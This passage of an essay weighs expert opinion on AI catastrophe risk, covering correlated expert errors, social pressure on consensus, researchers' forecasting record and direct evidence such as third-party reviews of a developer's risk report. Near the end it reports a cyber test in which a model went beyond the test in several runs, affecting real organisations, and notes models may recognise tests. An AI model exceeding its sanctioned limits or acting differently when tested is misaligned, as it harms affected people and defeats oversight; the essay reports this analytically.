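There is little sign that researchers copied Hinton's and Bengio's view of the danger in 2023. If they had, ESPAI's risk estimates should have risen by that October, and they didn't. Respondents' timelines did get shorter, and copying may have contributed, since Hinton and Bengio are famous and had just announced much shorter timelines. But respondents had also used the new chatbots and could have shortened their timelines independently.

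Researchers' lack of concern before 2023 may have owed more to copying. Krueger found that most of the researchers he met in 2013 had not really thought about the danger. If a student dismissed it because the senior people in the lab did, and newer students then picked up the same attitude, their agreement added nothing to the case for dismissing it. Because such a consensus rests on few people's judgment, a small amount of new public information can reverse it.

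### Why 350 signatures can count as ten

Experts can make the same mistakes without copying one another. They have often read the same papers, learned from the same teachers and tested the same models. Statisticians have a formula for how much this reduces the value of their combined opinion. Suppose n experts each estimate something, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of their average is

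σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m fully independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With a correlation of r = 0.1, the roughly 350 people who had signed the May statement on its first day count as about 10 independent experts. With r = 0.01 they count as 78, and with r = 0.3 as about three. The result can never exceed 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.1 a group of any size counts as at most 10 independent experts. The 0.1 is only an illustration. The formula is also meant for numerical estimates, whereas a signature is a yes or no from someone who chose to sign.

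The same discount applies to ESPAI. Its sample of 2,778 researchers measures the field's opinion much more precisely than a sample of 350 would. But if r is 0.1, the larger sample is hardly any better as evidence about AI, because both count as about 10 independent experts.

A few people with different sources of error can therefore provide more evidence than many with the same ones. Two groups of 175 experts would together count as about 19 independent people instead of 10 if one group's errors were unrelated to the other's. So the specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology who signed the May statement could add a lot to the evidence from the machine learning professors, provided they assessed the danger themselves rather than just trusting the professors. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are useful for the same reason, and their estimate of the risk was much lower.

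### Joshi on consensus under social pressure

People who never copy one another can still reach a misleading consensus if some of the evidence is awkward to mention. In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi (2022) gives the example of three engineers responsible for a dam. All three know that the builders used proper materials and that the structural engineering is sound, which are two good reasons to think the dam will hold. Each also knows a different reason to think it will break. One knows about unusually heavy rain, another about a defective spillway, and the third about a badly maintained outlet pipe. Local politicians are proud of the dam, so nobody mentions problems. If all the reasons have equal weight, each engineer sensibly concludes, by two reasons to one, that the dam will hold, even though together they know three reasons to think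 it will break and only two to think it will hold.

Joshi argues that anyone who knows about such pressure should be less confident in the consensus, even without knowing what evidence is missing. He compares the situation to drawing ten marbles from a jar of 100 and getting eight blue and two red. That would normally be good evidence that most of the marbles are blue. But if the red marbles are heavier and someone has shaken the jar, many of them may have sunk to the bottom. He also argues, following John Stuart Mill, that social pressure discourages people from looking for contrary evidence in the first place.

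The ridicule AI researchers faced for talking about extinction was a good reason to trust the field's calm less. The pressure probably hid less than it did in the case of the dam, because Bostrom and others had published the main arguments. Its larger effect may have been to discourage people from studying the danger at all. But pressure against a view is only a reason to be less confident in the opposing view. It is not evidence that the unpopular view is true, since many views are unpopular because they are wrong.

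Joshi's argument applies equally to pressure to express concern. People may hesitate to call the danger exaggerated if they work for a company whose chief executive signs warnings about it, or for a nonprofit that exists to prevent it. Suppose several of them each repeat an alarming experiment, fail to get the same result, and don't mention it. The evidence that reaches the public will then make AI look more dangerous than it is.

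However, people in the field at large still seem to face little penalty for dismissing the danger, as LeCun and the signatories of the British letter against "A.I. doom" did openly in 2023. Pressure inside a few organizations can hide evidence that only they have, but it can't hide flaws in a published experiment that thousands of outsiders are free to repeat.

We also can't assume that the pressure to sound worried and the pressure to sound calm now cancel out. Joshi considers a jar in which the red marbles' weight pulls them down, but they contain iron and a magnet pulls them up. If the two forces were exactly equal, a sample would be fair again, but someone who doesn't know how they compare should still be cautious. In AI, the two pressures affect different people and different kinds of evidence, since employers discourage revelations about the company more than general warnings.

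A more basic objection is that social pressure can usefully keep nonsense from spreading. Joshi accepts this where genuine experts have already taken the misleading evidence into account, as with a small, flawed study linking a vaccine to autism. But the public then depends on those experts, who must be free to share evidence with one another. In 2022 and 2023, most researchers who answered ESPAI's question about this thought people's concerns about AI came largely from misunderstanding. If they were right, discouraging those concerns might have done some good. But many researchers had thought little about smarter-than-human machines, so they probably weren't experts on this danger in the way epidemiologists are experts on vaccines.

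### How well researchers have predicted AI

Researchers can be sincere, independent and free to speak and still be bad at predicting the future. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack forecasting skill, and at least one of the respondents' forecasts now looks very poor.

In October 2023, respondents thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. They expected this last of the survey's 39 tasks, ten years after machines could wire a new house.

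AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in less than three years. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for flowing fluids can break down, with some point in the fluid starting to move infinitely fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents found the proof in 88 hours, using a strategy that two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed. That November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). These results also came sooner than the 22 years respondents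 had forecast for AI to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals.

The forecast was not strictly wrong, because an even chance within 27 years leaves some chance of success within three, and human mathematicians contributed to both proofs. It is also the most striking of 39 forecasts, and a fair test would score all of them. But its error was to expect too little of AI, and language models have mostly surprised researchers by doing more than expected. These models had already led Hinton, Bengio and ESPAI's respondents to expect human-level AI much sooner.

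If researchers expect powerful AI too late, they probably underestimate how soon any danger could arrive, but they don't necessarily underestimate the chance of catastrophe. Someone can be wrong by decades about when a machine will prove a theorem and still be right that it won't seek power, or that its developers will be able to stop it. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether people can control advanced AI, and a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't settle that. Researchers' poor record of predicting capabilities is a reason to give less weight to their median estimate of a 5% chance, but a better estimate could be higher or lower.

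Forecasters also get much less practice at predicting catastrophes. Researchers who were wrong about mathematics found out within three years and can adjust. Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, and a few more years of survival are consistent with both a 1% and a 20% risk. The risk also depends on things that AI researchers don't study, such as how governments and competing companies will behave.

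AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are probably unreliable but defends asking for them. Governments have to decide whether to speed up or regulate AI, and they can't do that without some guess about what AI will do. AI Impacts recommends treating researchers' numbers as rough estimates that justify urgent further analysis, and is wary of acting on the exact figures. This seems right. A median of 5% from informed people is a good reason to investigate a danger, but basing a policy on the difference between 5% and 3% would be a mistake.

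### Evidence that doesn't depend on opinion

Direct evidence can make expert opinion redundant. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check every step of an argument, so nobody had to take his word for it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day later. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it. A number theorist's opinion would have been useful evidence that the proof was correct before these checks, but it added almost nothing after them.

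An expert's opinion is evidence only to the extent that it adds to what the observer already knows. If Hinton's view of a model rested entirely on test results that an observer had read and understood just as well, hearing it should not change the observer's mind. Few people understand such results as well as Hinton does, so his view usually adds something, but it adds less for an observer who has read the results than for one who hasn't.

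There is much more direct evidence about AI systems than there was in 2023, although no computer can check whether AI will cause a catastrophe. One example comes from a hacking test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

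Anyone can assess that result without knowing how many researchers are worried. It is good evidence that a capable model doesn't always stay within the limits its users intend. It is much weaker evidence that a future system would take control from humanity, and experts' judgment is still useful for judging whether the first problem could lead to the second.

Companies also publish their reasons for thinking their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models (those with goals their developers didn't intend) into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Critics can challenge each claim separately, which they can't do with a signature or a survey answer of 5%.

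In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reason is more useful to know than the conclusion, because it will stop applying if the models become capable enough.

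Even with the review, outsiders still had to rely on testimony. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which the public can't read in full, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed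 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check these judgments against evidence they haven't seen, so they have to consider how well METR can judge such evidence and how freely it can speak. They would ask the same questions about any expert who signs a warning. They at least know that evidence is missing, because METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and to say whether METR's findings depended on it.
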